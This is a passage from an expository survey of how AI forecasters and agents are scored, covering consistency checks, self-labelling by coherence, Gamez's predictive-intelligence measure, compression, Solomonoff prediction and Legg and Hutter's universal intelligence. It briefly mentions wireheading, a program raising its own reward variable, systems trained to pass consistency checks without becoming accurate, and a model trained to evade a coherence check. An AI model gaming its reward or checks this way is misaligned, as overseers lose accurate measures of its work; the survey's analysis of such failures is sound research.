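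They then compared the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores. A correlation near 1 would mean that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The table gives the results for six of the checks and for all ten combined. The last column, which isn't part of the study, gives the result for a forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

| What should hold | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | 50% for everything |
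|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| The same for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
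| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

Whether consistency goes with accuracy depends heavily on the check. On the news questions, models whose forecasts for an event and its opposite came closer to adding up to 100% were, if anything, slightly less accurate. One possible reason is that a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. A forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten, and the three he fails were the ones that best predicted accuracy on the news questions. Passing those three requires giving different probabilities to different events, which is a small step towards what Murphy called resolution.

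Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency score in the table correlated only slightly more strongly. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far forecasts stray from what random sampling would produce, had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

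Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model's forecasts more consistent also makes them more accurate. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, such as about an event and its negation, and adjusted the answers to the consistent values that a trader would have bet on. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

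This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a gain only for the related forecasts taken together. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, and it rains. The repair changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The total squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32, but the error of the rain forecast alone rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The total gain is also small. For a pair that adds up to 110%, it is 0.005, or 0.0025 per forecast, which would be hard to notice.

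### Letting a model label its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much more success with a method that they call internal coherence maximization. It starts with a model that has only learned to predict text, and a list of claims without labels, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. The aim is to label each claim true or false without any help from people. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

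score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The program measures mutual predictability by hiding one label at a time, showing the model all the others, and adding up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. One example of a contradiction is two different answers to the same problem both labelled "true". The number α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that doesn't, which makes it less likely to get stuck.

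Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels that this search produced. On maths solutions, the trained model was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a model trained on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two models scored 90.9% and 92.0%. On a test of which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, the model trained on the search's labels scored 68.0% and one trained on human annotators' labels scored 65.5%, although the "correct" answer here is only the one that a majority of four people preferred.

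Very little of this success comes from strict logical consistency. An earlier method, which searches inside the model for a signal that satisfies simple logical constraints, got 67%, 63% and 53% on the same three tasks. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the earlier method doesn't retrain the model. But Wen and colleagues also ran their own method without the penalty for contradictions. It did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on the helpfulness test it nearly always collapsed into giving every claim the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that the logical rules mainly prevent this kind of collapse.

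Two of their other experiments show how labels can be consistent and wrong. In one, the task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people labelled pairs of posts without ever contradicting themselves, and were right about 60% of the time on the test examples. The model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time. In the other, the researchers decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way of knowing this, and the method did no better than guessing. Its labels presumably agreed with some other idea of what makes a poem good.

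Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define coherence as the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers taken together, on a logarithmic scale:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + …

In their example, a model has to say which sauces people use on burgers and fries. It gives mustard a probability of 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.30 for burgers, and ketchup 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.30 for fries. Answering each question separately favours mustard and ketchup, but the model gives that pair a probability of only 0.175, because it estimates that only half of the people who put mustard on burgers have ketchup with fries. It also estimates that everyone who has mayonnaise on one has it on the other, so mayonnaise for both has a probability of 0.30 and is the more coherent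 set of answers. Considering the questions together uses what the model has learned about which sauces people combine, which separate answers would miss.

How people really eat affects the calculation only through the model's probabilities, and the main theorem makes this explicit. Qiu and colleagues consider learning from a few labelled examples with a penalty on improbable sets of answers. They prove that a guaranteed minimum for accuracy is highest when the probabilities used in the penalty are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They measure closeness by the expected extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities. The theorem thus assumes that the probabilities match the world well and shows how to make the most of that match. It applies only to worst cases, under an assumption that Qiu and colleagues call strong. The further claim that maximising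 coherence alone would do as well is a conjecture.

Their experiments are small. A Llama model with a billion parameters got 24.9% of a set of maths problems right at first, and 35.6% after 40 rounds of revising its answers in light of one another. Taking the best round of each run gives an average of 45.9%, but picking that round requires knowing the correct answers. In early trials the results varied a lot and the answers occasionally collapsed into a narrow range, so the researchers kept mixing in answers produced from the original context. They suspect, but haven't shown, that the procedure can drift towards answers that are highly coherent but less accurate.

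In a different test, a very small model scored maths solutions by GPT-5, some honest and some deliberately misleading. It rated the misleading solutions as more probable when it scored each one alone, but the honest ones scored higher when it measured how much solutions to related problems supported one another. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a false argument has to avoid truths that would expose it, so it fits poorly with solutions to related problems. They add that the method might not work against a model trained to evade it.

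Consistency is most useful as a stand-in for truth when a system has learned from plenty of evidence about the subject and makes different mistakes on different questions, because a mistake on one question will then conflict with correct answers to others. It becomes less useful once developers train a system to pass consistency checks, because the system can learn to pass them without becoming more accurate. Consistency also can't reveal a mistake that affects all the answers in the same way. Suppose a route planner uses a year-old map, and a bridge on it has since closed. The planner may give a 98% chance that the bridge is open and a 2% chance that it is closed, and its journey times, detours and fuel estimates will all be consistent with an open bridge. Asking more questions about the map would not reveal the mistake, but visiting the bridge would.

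## Defining intelligence by how well predictions match the environment

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence by how well a system's predictions match what is actually there. The main example comes from David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, who wanted one scale for humans, animals and machines. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), he hypothesized that prediction is the most important component of intelligence, so an accurate measure of how well a system predicts would also be an accurate measure of its intelligence. He published a revised version of the proposal in *P* (2025).

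### Why Gamez leaves out goals and rewards

Earlier universal measures, such as Legg and Hutter's, score an agent by the goals it achieves or the rewards it collects across many environments. Gamez objects that this confuses working out what to do with being able to do it. For example, two agents that want to move a heavy rock 50 metres might come up with the same plan when only one is strong enough to carry it out. The strong agent will get a higher intelligence score on a measure that counts rewards, although the two differ only in strength.

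Gamez also worries about where a machine's goals come from. In an environment that switches at random between 1 and 0, an agent could adopt every possible pattern of the next thousand steps as a goal and be sure to achieve one of them by doing nothing. A program that stores its reward in a variable could simply increase the variable, a trick known as wireheading. Gamez thinks rewards are a poor guide to intelligence even among people. Drinking beer and watching Netflix is very rewarding, and clever people often choose goals they are unlikely to reach.

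A tester can deal with some of these problems by choosing the goals in advance and keeping the reward counter out of the agent's reach. The rock example is harder to deal with, and it's a good reason to separate intelligence from strength. But because Gamez's measure separates them, it can't rank systems by capability in the sense of what they can bring about. By design, it gives both agents the same score, even though only the strong one can move the rock.

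The positive case for the hypothesis is weaker. Gamez cites theories that the brain's main job is to predict its inputs, but he says there is little evidence for them. He also argues that an agent with perfect predictions would know what would happen in any circumstances, so it could plan the actions most likely to achieve its goals. This supports only the weaker claim that prediction is valuable to an agent that can plan and act.

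### How the score works

The algorithm starts with the agent's internal states, such as sensor readings or stored variables. A robot, a dog and a human in the same room sense different things, so Gamez compares each agent's predictions with its own later internal states rather than with an outsider's description of the room. A prediction is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a reading will be 35 and a 30% chance that it will be 37. Predictions can also be about the past or the right label for a picture, so a face-recognition program makes predictions too.

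To compare the predicted probabilities with the actual ones, Gamez uses the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

H = √(½ × Σ(√p − √q)²)

match = 1 − H

Here p is the probability the agent gave to a value, q is the probability that the value occurs, and the sum runs over all possible values. The match is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and 0 when they don't overlap. If a route planner gives the tunnel a 70% chance of jamming and it jams on 90% of such evenings, the match is 0.82.

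The next step is to add up the matches for every internal state, every moment the agent makes predictions about, and every state of the environment the agent can distinguish. An agent that can't see colour can't distinguish a light that flashes red and then green from one that flashes green and then red, so the two count as one state.

Since simple environments are easier to predict, Gamez then multiplies the total by a measure of how complicated the predictions are:

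predictive intelligence in one environment = (K ÷ L) × total match

L is the length of the predictions written out in full, and K is their length after compression. A long list of identical predictions compresses to almost nothing, so it gets a very low score. Ideally K would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the predictions. No method can calculate that in general, so Gamez uses the length of a compression program's output instead.

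Combining several environments requires another correction, because otherwise an agent could double its score by repeating its performance in a nearly identical maze:

crystallised intelligence = (joint complexity ÷ sum of separate complexities) × sum of scores

The joint complexity is the length of the shortest description of all the environments together. One description covers two nearly identical mazes, so the factor is about ½, and an agent that scores 100 in each maze gets 100 overall. For two unrelated environments, the factor is close to 1, and an agent with the same scores gets about 200.

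This correction can raise an agent's overall score when the agent fails at something new. Suppose a tester adds a third environment that is just as complex as the two mazes but unrelated to them, and the agent scores nothing in it. The factor rises from ½ to ⅔, so the overall score rises from 100 to 133. Discounting each environment separately for its overlap with the others would avoid this.

The word "crystallised" comes from psychology, where it means stored knowledge and methods. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and Gamez defines it as the rate at which the crystallised score changes. Agents that learn quickly have high fluid intelligence as long as they have something left to learn. An agent that already predicts its environments perfectly has none, at least until it enters a new environment.

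### The experiments

Gamez tested the 2021 measure on a simple agent in computer-generated mazes. The agent can turn left, turn right or try to jump forward, which fails if a wall is in the way. Its sensors detect what is in its own square and whether the squares in front and to each side contain a wall, a reward or nothing. The agent predicts from experience what its sensors will detect after each action, and if it has no relevant experience, it gives every possible reading the same probability.

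The program first has the agent try every movement in every location with learning switched off, and records the readings. Different squares can look alike to the agent, so the same move can lead to different readings. The records show how often each reading really occurs, which the program can compare with the agent's predictions. The program then switches learning back on and calculates the crystallised score as the agent explores. To get the fluid score, it fits a smooth curve to the crystallised score and takes the curve's slope.

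The experiment showed that a computer can calculate both scores in real time for a small system. It didn't test whether agents with higher scores find more rewards or do anything else better. Nobody has yet shown that Gamez's score measures more than prediction in mazes. Gamez criticizes animal intelligence tests for the same reason. He says IQ tests are plausible because people who do well on them also tend to earn advanced degrees and do well in careers such as science, but nobody can show that a test for octopuses or bees measures more than the ability to pass the test.

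In the 2025 version, Gamez adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its normal environment, and takes into account the complexity of both the predictions and the environment as the agent perceives it. He repeated the test in a virtual maze and added an agent that predicts time series (sequences of measurements taken over time). Both experiments tested whether the calculation is practical. He suggests that the measure could eventually rank humans, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale, where zero means no intelligence and twice the number means twice as much.

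### Credit for guessing and for false confidence

One obstacle to a ratio scale is that, on the 2021 formula, an agent that knows nothing does quite well. Suppose that an event is certain to happen and the agent gives it a probability of 50%. When only one outcome is possible, the match simplifies to

match = 1 − √(1 − √p)

where p is the probability that the agent gave to that outcome. For p = 0.5 this is 0.46, so the agent gets nearly half marks for having no idea.

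The compression factor lowers the total match of an agent that always predicts 50%, because its predictions are all alike. It barely lowers the total for an agent that picks each probability at random between 0 and 1, because random numbers hardly compress. That agent's average match is 0.47 for events whose outcome is certain. Suppose a lamp never goes out, and two agents predict whether it will be on in each of the next 1,000 seconds. The agent that understands the lamp predicts 100% every time and has a total match of 1,000. If compression shrinks its predictions to 1% of their length, its score is 10. The agent that guesses at random has a total match of about 467, and its score is nearly as high. The 2025 version takes the complexity of the perceived environment into account, which could remove the random agent's advantage, since the lamp is equally simple for both agents.

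Random guessing earns credit under this measure, so Gamez suggests subtracting the match that a random set of probabilities would get. He is uneasy about this because an agent that did worse than chance would then have negative intelligence. He also suggests taking a logarithm, since the scores get very large in complex environments. Taking a logarithm would be hard to reconcile with a ratio scale, because doubling the original score would only add a fixed amount to the new one.

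A more serious problem arises when the tester can compare a prediction with only one outcome. In the maze, the program can repeat every move and find out how often each reading follows. Most situations outside a simulation happen only once. The tunnel, for example, either jams that evening or doesn't. The match is then not a proper score, so an agent can gain by exaggerating. The table shows the effect when the true chance of a jam is 70%. For the match, unlike the Brier score, higher is better.

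| Reported chance | Match with the true 70% | Average match with single outcomes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.515 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the agent says 70%, its match is 0.596 on evenings when the tunnel jams and 0.327 when it doesn't, which averages 0.515. If it says 100%, its match is 1 on seven evenings in ten and 0 on the other three, which averages 0.70. This measure therefore ranks the agent that exaggerates well above the honest one, while the Brier score ranks the honest one first. Even with a fair coin, an agent that is sure of heads averages 0.50, compared with 0.46 for one that says 50%.

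Subtracting a baseline for random guessing wouldn't fix this, because it takes the same amount away from both reports. Squaring the Hellinger distance would only reduce the exaggeration, since the best report would then be about 84%. A tester who can't repeat the situation would do better with the Brier score or log loss, both of which were available long before 2021.

### A system that predicts its own counters

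Gamez offers his own counterexample, in which a system creates a large number of internal variables that go up by 1 at every step and then predicts their future values perfectly. Because of the compression factor, each counter would add very little to the score. But the system could use its counters in any environment, so these small amounts would add up to a high overall score even if the system had no information about its surroundings.

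To fix this, Gamez proposes weighting each internal state by how strongly it is connected to the environment. A tester could estimate the connection using mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, or Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one series help predict a second. Gamez points out that the tester would have to decide which features of the environment to check, and that searching all the combinations for the strongest connection could take an impossible amount of computing. These measures can also indicate a connection where there isn't one. For example, an internal counter that goes up every second will match a wall clock perfectly, even if the system has never received any input from the clock.

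The counters cause trouble because the algorithm compares one part of an agent with another part. This is convenient when agents have very different senses, but a high score then doesn't guarantee a match with the world. The repair ties the score to the world again, but it requires the tester to describe the environment independently of the agent, which Gamez had hoped to avoid.

He accepts that any score is relative to the environments in which it was measured. He also hopes that regulators could use the scores to identify dangerous AI systems, and mentions human psychology and computer hacking as areas where good prediction would be a warning sign. Regulators would need a separate score for each area to do this, because a system that was dangerously good at predicting people could have the same total score as one that was very good at predicting tides.

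### Three other formulas

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, compare a system's world model directly with the world. For them a world model consists of general kinds, such as vehicles, the actions that things can perform, particular objects, such as one van, and the relationships among all of these. They turn the distance between this model and the real world into a score for knowledge:

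knowledge = 1 ÷ (1 + distance)

A perfect model scores 1, a model at a distance of 1 scores ½, and a model at a distance of 3 scores ¼. This score measures only knowledge. The full formula adds the quality of the system's plans, divided by the time it takes to choose them, and three terms for how much its knowledge, planning and speed improve with new data.

In the planning term, a plan is scored by its consequences inside the system's own world model. A delivery system that wrongly lists the bridge as open could get full marks for planning a route across it and would lose marks only for knowledge. This separation is reasonable, but it makes the overall result depend heavily on how much each part counts. The formula has six weights for its parts and four more inside the distance, and Sritriratanarak and Garcia don't recommend values for any of them.

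They also don't explain how to calculate the distance. Subtracting one van's position from another is easy, but it's unclear what it would mean to subtract one system's concept of ownership from another's and square the result. They call measurement the biggest challenge for their proposal. Measurement is hard partly because the tester's knowledge of the world is also incomplete. If a chess program discovered a connection between chess and some branch of mathematics, a tester who had missed the connection would score the program's world model incorrectly. They conclude that an absolute test of intelligence is probably impossible, but that one relative to the observer's own intelligence may be possible. They also want testers to be able to apply the definition by looking only at inputs and outputs, which is in tension with a first term that refers to a model inside the system.

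Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, gives the match with reality a more modest role and a formula that people can actually use. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract, and Chojecki's version ranks AI systems by ten abilities, including planning, memory and tool use. One of the ten is world-model fidelity. The system gives probabilities for statements that a tester can check, and its raw score is

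fidelity = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ reference predictor's Brier score)

The reference predictor answers the same questions using something simple, such as the overall frequency of the event. Any system that does worse than the reference gets zero. The forecaster who says 30% every day has a Brier score of 0.21. With that forecaster as the reference, the one who says 90% on rainy days and 20% on dry days has a fidelity of 0.85.

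The desert forecaster who always says 1% gets an excellent Brier score without any skill. Dividing by a reference score corrects for this. If the reference forecast is also 1%, the forecaster's fidelity is zero, but if it is always 50%, the same forecasts have a fidelity of 0.96. The choice of reference therefore matters as much as the choice of questions, and Chojecki requires testers to register the reference in advance.

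Chojecki then rescales the result, so that a strong baseline gets 0 and a target such as an expert team gets 1, and combines the ten abilities in a weighted geometric mean. Fidelity has a tenth of the total weight. Doubling the fidelity score alone raises the index by only 7%, but a fidelity of zero makes the index zero, whatever the other nine scores are. Chojecki's "Full AGI" level requires a fidelity of at least 0.85. So Chojecki treats accurate belief as one component of capability and requires some of it by definition, without testing whether systems with inaccurate beliefs fail at the other tasks.

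The proposal in Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, sounds similar but measures something else. They call it "bi-predictability", and also "Predictive Coherence", which is yet another sense of "coherence". It is the share of the information in an interaction that successive states have in common. For a system that doesn't act, the formula is

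P = I(S; S′) ÷ (H(S) + H(S′))

S is the present state and S′ is the next one. H now stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a state, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(S; S′) is the mutual information between the two states. Since it can't be greater than the entropy of either state, P can't be greater than ½ outside quantum physics. For an agent, the formula includes its action, A:

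P = I(S, A; S′) ÷ (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

Suppose a lamp is on half the time, and an agent presses its switch at random half the time. The lamp's state, the agent's choice and the lamp's next state each have one bit of entropy. The state and the choice together determine the next state, so they share one bit with it. P is that one bit divided by the three bits of total entropy, or about 0.33. If the agent never presses the switch, its choice has no entropy and the lamp stays as it was, so P rises to 0.5. An agent with complete control over the lamp therefore scores lower when it uses that control than when it does nothing.

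Hafez and colleagues expect this pattern and describe it as a tradeoff that comes with being able to act. They found a P of about 0.48 in simulations of a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. P was 0.33 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that they controlled with trained AI agents. The pendulum's higher P does not mean it is more capable than the robot.

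P is more useful for detecting disturbances. In 168 trials, the robot was disturbed in one of eight ways, such as by changing gravity or adding noise to its observations. A monitor that used P and three related signals detected 89% of the disturbances, while one based on the robot's reward detected 44%. These rates exclude runs with an unstable starting period. The monitor using P also reacted sooner, after a median of 42 time windows instead of 184. Part of this speed advantage comes from having four signals that can each trigger a detection, since P alone took 74 windows.

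P doesn't depend on whether the agent's beliefs are true. The monitor calculates it from a record of observations, actions and outcomes, without looking inside the agent. If the agent pressed the lamp's switch just as often but believed the switch controlled the radio, the record would be the same and so would P. Hafez and colleagues don't equate a high P with intelligence, which they say requires a system to learn, to monitor how well its learning works, and to change what it can observe and do when the learning stops working. They argue that current AI systems can act on predictions but don't meet this standard.

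### Adding benefit to prediction

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo compares prediction with five other definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, and learning efficiently. He borrows his criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of a vague everyday concept can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory.

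Carnap's criteria are similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it has almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word. A definition that refers to memory may be inexact, because "memory" means different things for people and computers. For instance, engineers can add memory to a machine but not to a person. A fruitful definition helps scientists formulate laws and make measurements, and Chen asks in particular whether a definition is testable.

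By these criteria, Chen finds that definitions in terms of prediction explain a lot and are practical to test, but they don't adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and its benefits. For example, someone can forecast rain perfectly and still leave their umbrella at home. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. He calls the second ability "gainability".

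The amendment brings the definition closer to capability, but it also restores much of what Gamez removed. Of the two agents with the rock, only the strong one can benefit from the plan, so it may count as more intelligent on Chen's definition. To measure the benefit, a tester has to decide what is good for the agent, which again means choosing goals or rewards. The tester also needs a rule for comparing an excellent forecaster who gains little from her forecasts with a mediocre one who gains a lot.

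## Compression and model evidence as measures of intelligence

Gamez used a compression program to discount predictions that are too easy. Other researchers have made compression itself the measure of intelligence, because a system that can predict a record of events can also store it in less space.

### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

Suppose a control room reports the state of a tunnel every hour as a string of zeros and ones. The tunnel has four possible states, so each report could use two digits, or bits. But the tunnel is clear half the time, so using a shorter string for "clear" saves space.

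| State | Probability | Code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Jammed | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Closed | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

This code needs 1.75 bits per report on average. The receiver can tell where each report ends, because no string in the code is the beginning of another. The lengths follow a rule:

code length = −log₂(probability)

The rule works because short strings are scarce. Once "0" means "clear", every other report has to begin with 1, so "clear" uses up half of all possible strings. A string of length L uses up a share of 2^(−L), and these shares, like probabilities, can't add up to more than 1. The average report is shortest when each state's share equals its probability.

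False beliefs make the reports longer. Suppose the control room had the probabilities backwards, with 1/2 for "closed", 1/4 for "jammed" and 1/8 each for "slow" and "clear". Its code would then average 2.625 bits per report, more than the 2 bits needed without compression.

For a long record, the sender can change the probabilities after every report, as long as the receiver runs the same program to compute the new ones. Arithmetic coding keeps the total length within about two bits of the sum of the −log₂ p terms. That sum is the total log loss, with logarithms to base 2, so the forecaster with the lower log loss on a long record can also compress it further. Any code can also be used as a forecaster by assigning each report a probability of 2^(−length).

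*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes Mahoney's proposal, based on this equivalence, to replace the Turing test with a text compression test. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. At the time, the best compression programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English. People, who can also draw on general knowledge and follow an argument, needed about 1. Legg and Hutter mention the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily turn into a general artificial intelligence. A young child knows a lot about how to deal with the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

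### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, or K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, which is the limit of how far the string can be compressed. The program runs on a reference machine, chosen from the universal machines, which are computers that can imitate any other computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most long random strings have no program much shorter than themselves.

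In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used program lengths to assign probabilities to every possible sequence of zeros and ones:

prior probability of x = sum of 2^(−program length) over programs whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. The result is roughly the chance of getting x by tossing a coin for each bit of the program. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a string that begins with ten zeros. A two-line Python program prints zeros forever, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes several more lines. If the first program is 20 bits long and the second 25, and we ignore all the others, the first has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the second. The chance that the next digit is a zero is then 32/33, or about 97%.

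This method has a remarkable guarantee. If the shortest program for a sequence has K bits, the prior gives that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), however long it continues. Therefore

total log loss in bits ≤ K

Whenever the method gives the digit that comes next a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that this can happen at most K times. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. When the sequence is partly random, the same argument limits the method's *extra* log loss, compared with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, to the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities.

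### Rewards instead of accuracy

Legg and Hutter used these ideas to define intelligence for any agent. Their informal definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formula is

universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(environment)) × expected total reward

The sum includes every environment that a computer can simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's weight. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, as IQ tests do. Nearly everyone expects 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58.

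They work out how some simple agents would score. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than one that acts at random. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

This measure adds up rewards, so the accuracy of an agent's beliefs matters only if it affects the rewards the agent receives. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent there could fail to predict anything and still receive the maximum.

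Agents with the same beliefs can also get different scores. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns more than five times as much as resting for both turns. Even if both have perfectly accurate tables of what each action leads to, an agent that considers only the next reward will rest, while one that considers the next two will climb.

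Özkural (2017), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*, turns the formula into something much closer to a correspondence measure. He keeps the weights and replaces reward with predictive fit, which for a single model is

fit = 2^(−length of the model) × product of the probabilities it gave to the right answers

Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a code length:

total code length = length of the model + Σ −log₂(probability given to the right answer)

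The first term can make a more accurate model score worse. Suppose one model of the tunnel predicts a 90% chance of a jam every evening. Another also uses football fixtures, which saves 0.1 bits per evening but makes the program 200 bits longer. After 1,000 evenings it has saved only 100 bits, so its total is still longer, and it becomes shorter only after 2,000 evenings.

Özkural defends leaving out rewards by arguing that an agent could predict the total reward that would follow each action and pick the action with the highest prediction. He thinks the picking requires no intelligence, so the predictions must contain all the intelligence. But he is counting planning as prediction. Someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly may be bad at predicting which moves win, and learning to predict that is most of learning to play. The argument therefore doesn't show that a true picture of the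 environment is enough for intelligence.

### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explains why. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, a tester would have to run all the shorter ones. Some of these will still be running after a long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. The search can keep improving its estimate, but the tester can't know when it has finished.

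Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test that people can run in practice. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version, uses environments that respond quickly, and adjusts their difficulty to the agent's level. The tester can stop at any time and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. If the agent's actions affect only its rewards, not its observations, the test measures sequence prediction without planning. Testers could therefore measure prediction and action separately and see whether the two scores rank systems in the same order.

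In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) instead generate environments by writing random programs in a language with a handful of symbols. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 computation steps in a turn, and average the agent's rewards over the rest. Short programs come up more often by chance, so simpler environments get more weight. Each program runs once with its normal rewards and once with the signs reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

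### Why powerful predictors must be complicated

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, found a further limit on any predictor that a computer can run. A program can run the predictor to get its prediction for the next binary digit, then print the other digit. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the program's output. Yet this output is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions.

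It follows that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. By "learn", Legg means that the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Some predictors that can learn all these sequences have a complexity not much greater than n. A very simple predictor can't learn all sequences of even moderate complexity, but it can learn some very complex ones. For example, if a million random digits come before an endless run of zeros, a predictor that always predicts zero will be right once the zeros begin.

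Randomising doesn't help the predictor, although it allowed Foster and Vohra's forecaster to pass calibration tests. The program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and print the less likely digit each time, so the predictor does no better than chance. Solomonoff's method is exempt from this argument only because no computer can run it. Legg adds that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical analysis of predictors is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements have no proof.

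This doesn't rule out a very good large predictor. The sequence that defeats a predictor with a million-bit program may be about as complex as the predictor, and would then have a weight of only about 2^(−1,000,000) in Legg and Hutter's sum. But every real system fails in some environments, and different systems fail in different ones, so their ranking depends on how much weight each environment gets.

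### Choosing the reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. The constant doesn't depend on the string, but it can be arbitrarily large if any machine is allowed. Neth points out that on a "gruesome" machine, the program that prints ten zeros and then ones can be shorter than the one that prints only zeros. Solomonoff's method would then predict a one after ten zeros.

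Hibbard proved in 2009 that the right choice of machine lets a single environment decide every agent's score almost completely. For any environment and any small number ε, some reference machine gives

½ × reward in that environment ≤ score < ½ × reward in that environment + ε

One way to get this result is to give the chosen environment a one-bit program and make the programs for all the others very long. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue's score rises from very low to nearly the highest possible. The same trick works on Özkural's measure because changing the weights has this effect whether they multiply rewards or accuracy.

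Leike and Hutter illustrate this with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which weights every computable environment by its simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. Leike and Hutter construct another machine that makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from a certain routine. AIXI follows the routine as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and it never learns that its expectation about departing is wrong. If the routine is bad enough, AIXI's score on the original test is close to the minimum.

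Changing the machine that weights the test's environments can also lower AIXI's score, even if AIXI itself stays the same. One machine gives almost all the weight to an environment that permanently punishes any agent that takes AIXI's first action and rewards any agent that starts differently. AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that start differently score close to 1. Any routine that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, gets very nearly the highest available score under some machine.

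Prediction depends less than action on the choice of universal machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine alters the limit on Solomonoff's prediction errors by only a constant, but that AIXI can have no such guarantee. This is because a predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. That is an advantage of measuring accuracy instead of reward, although the constant can be larger than the number of predictions in any actual test.

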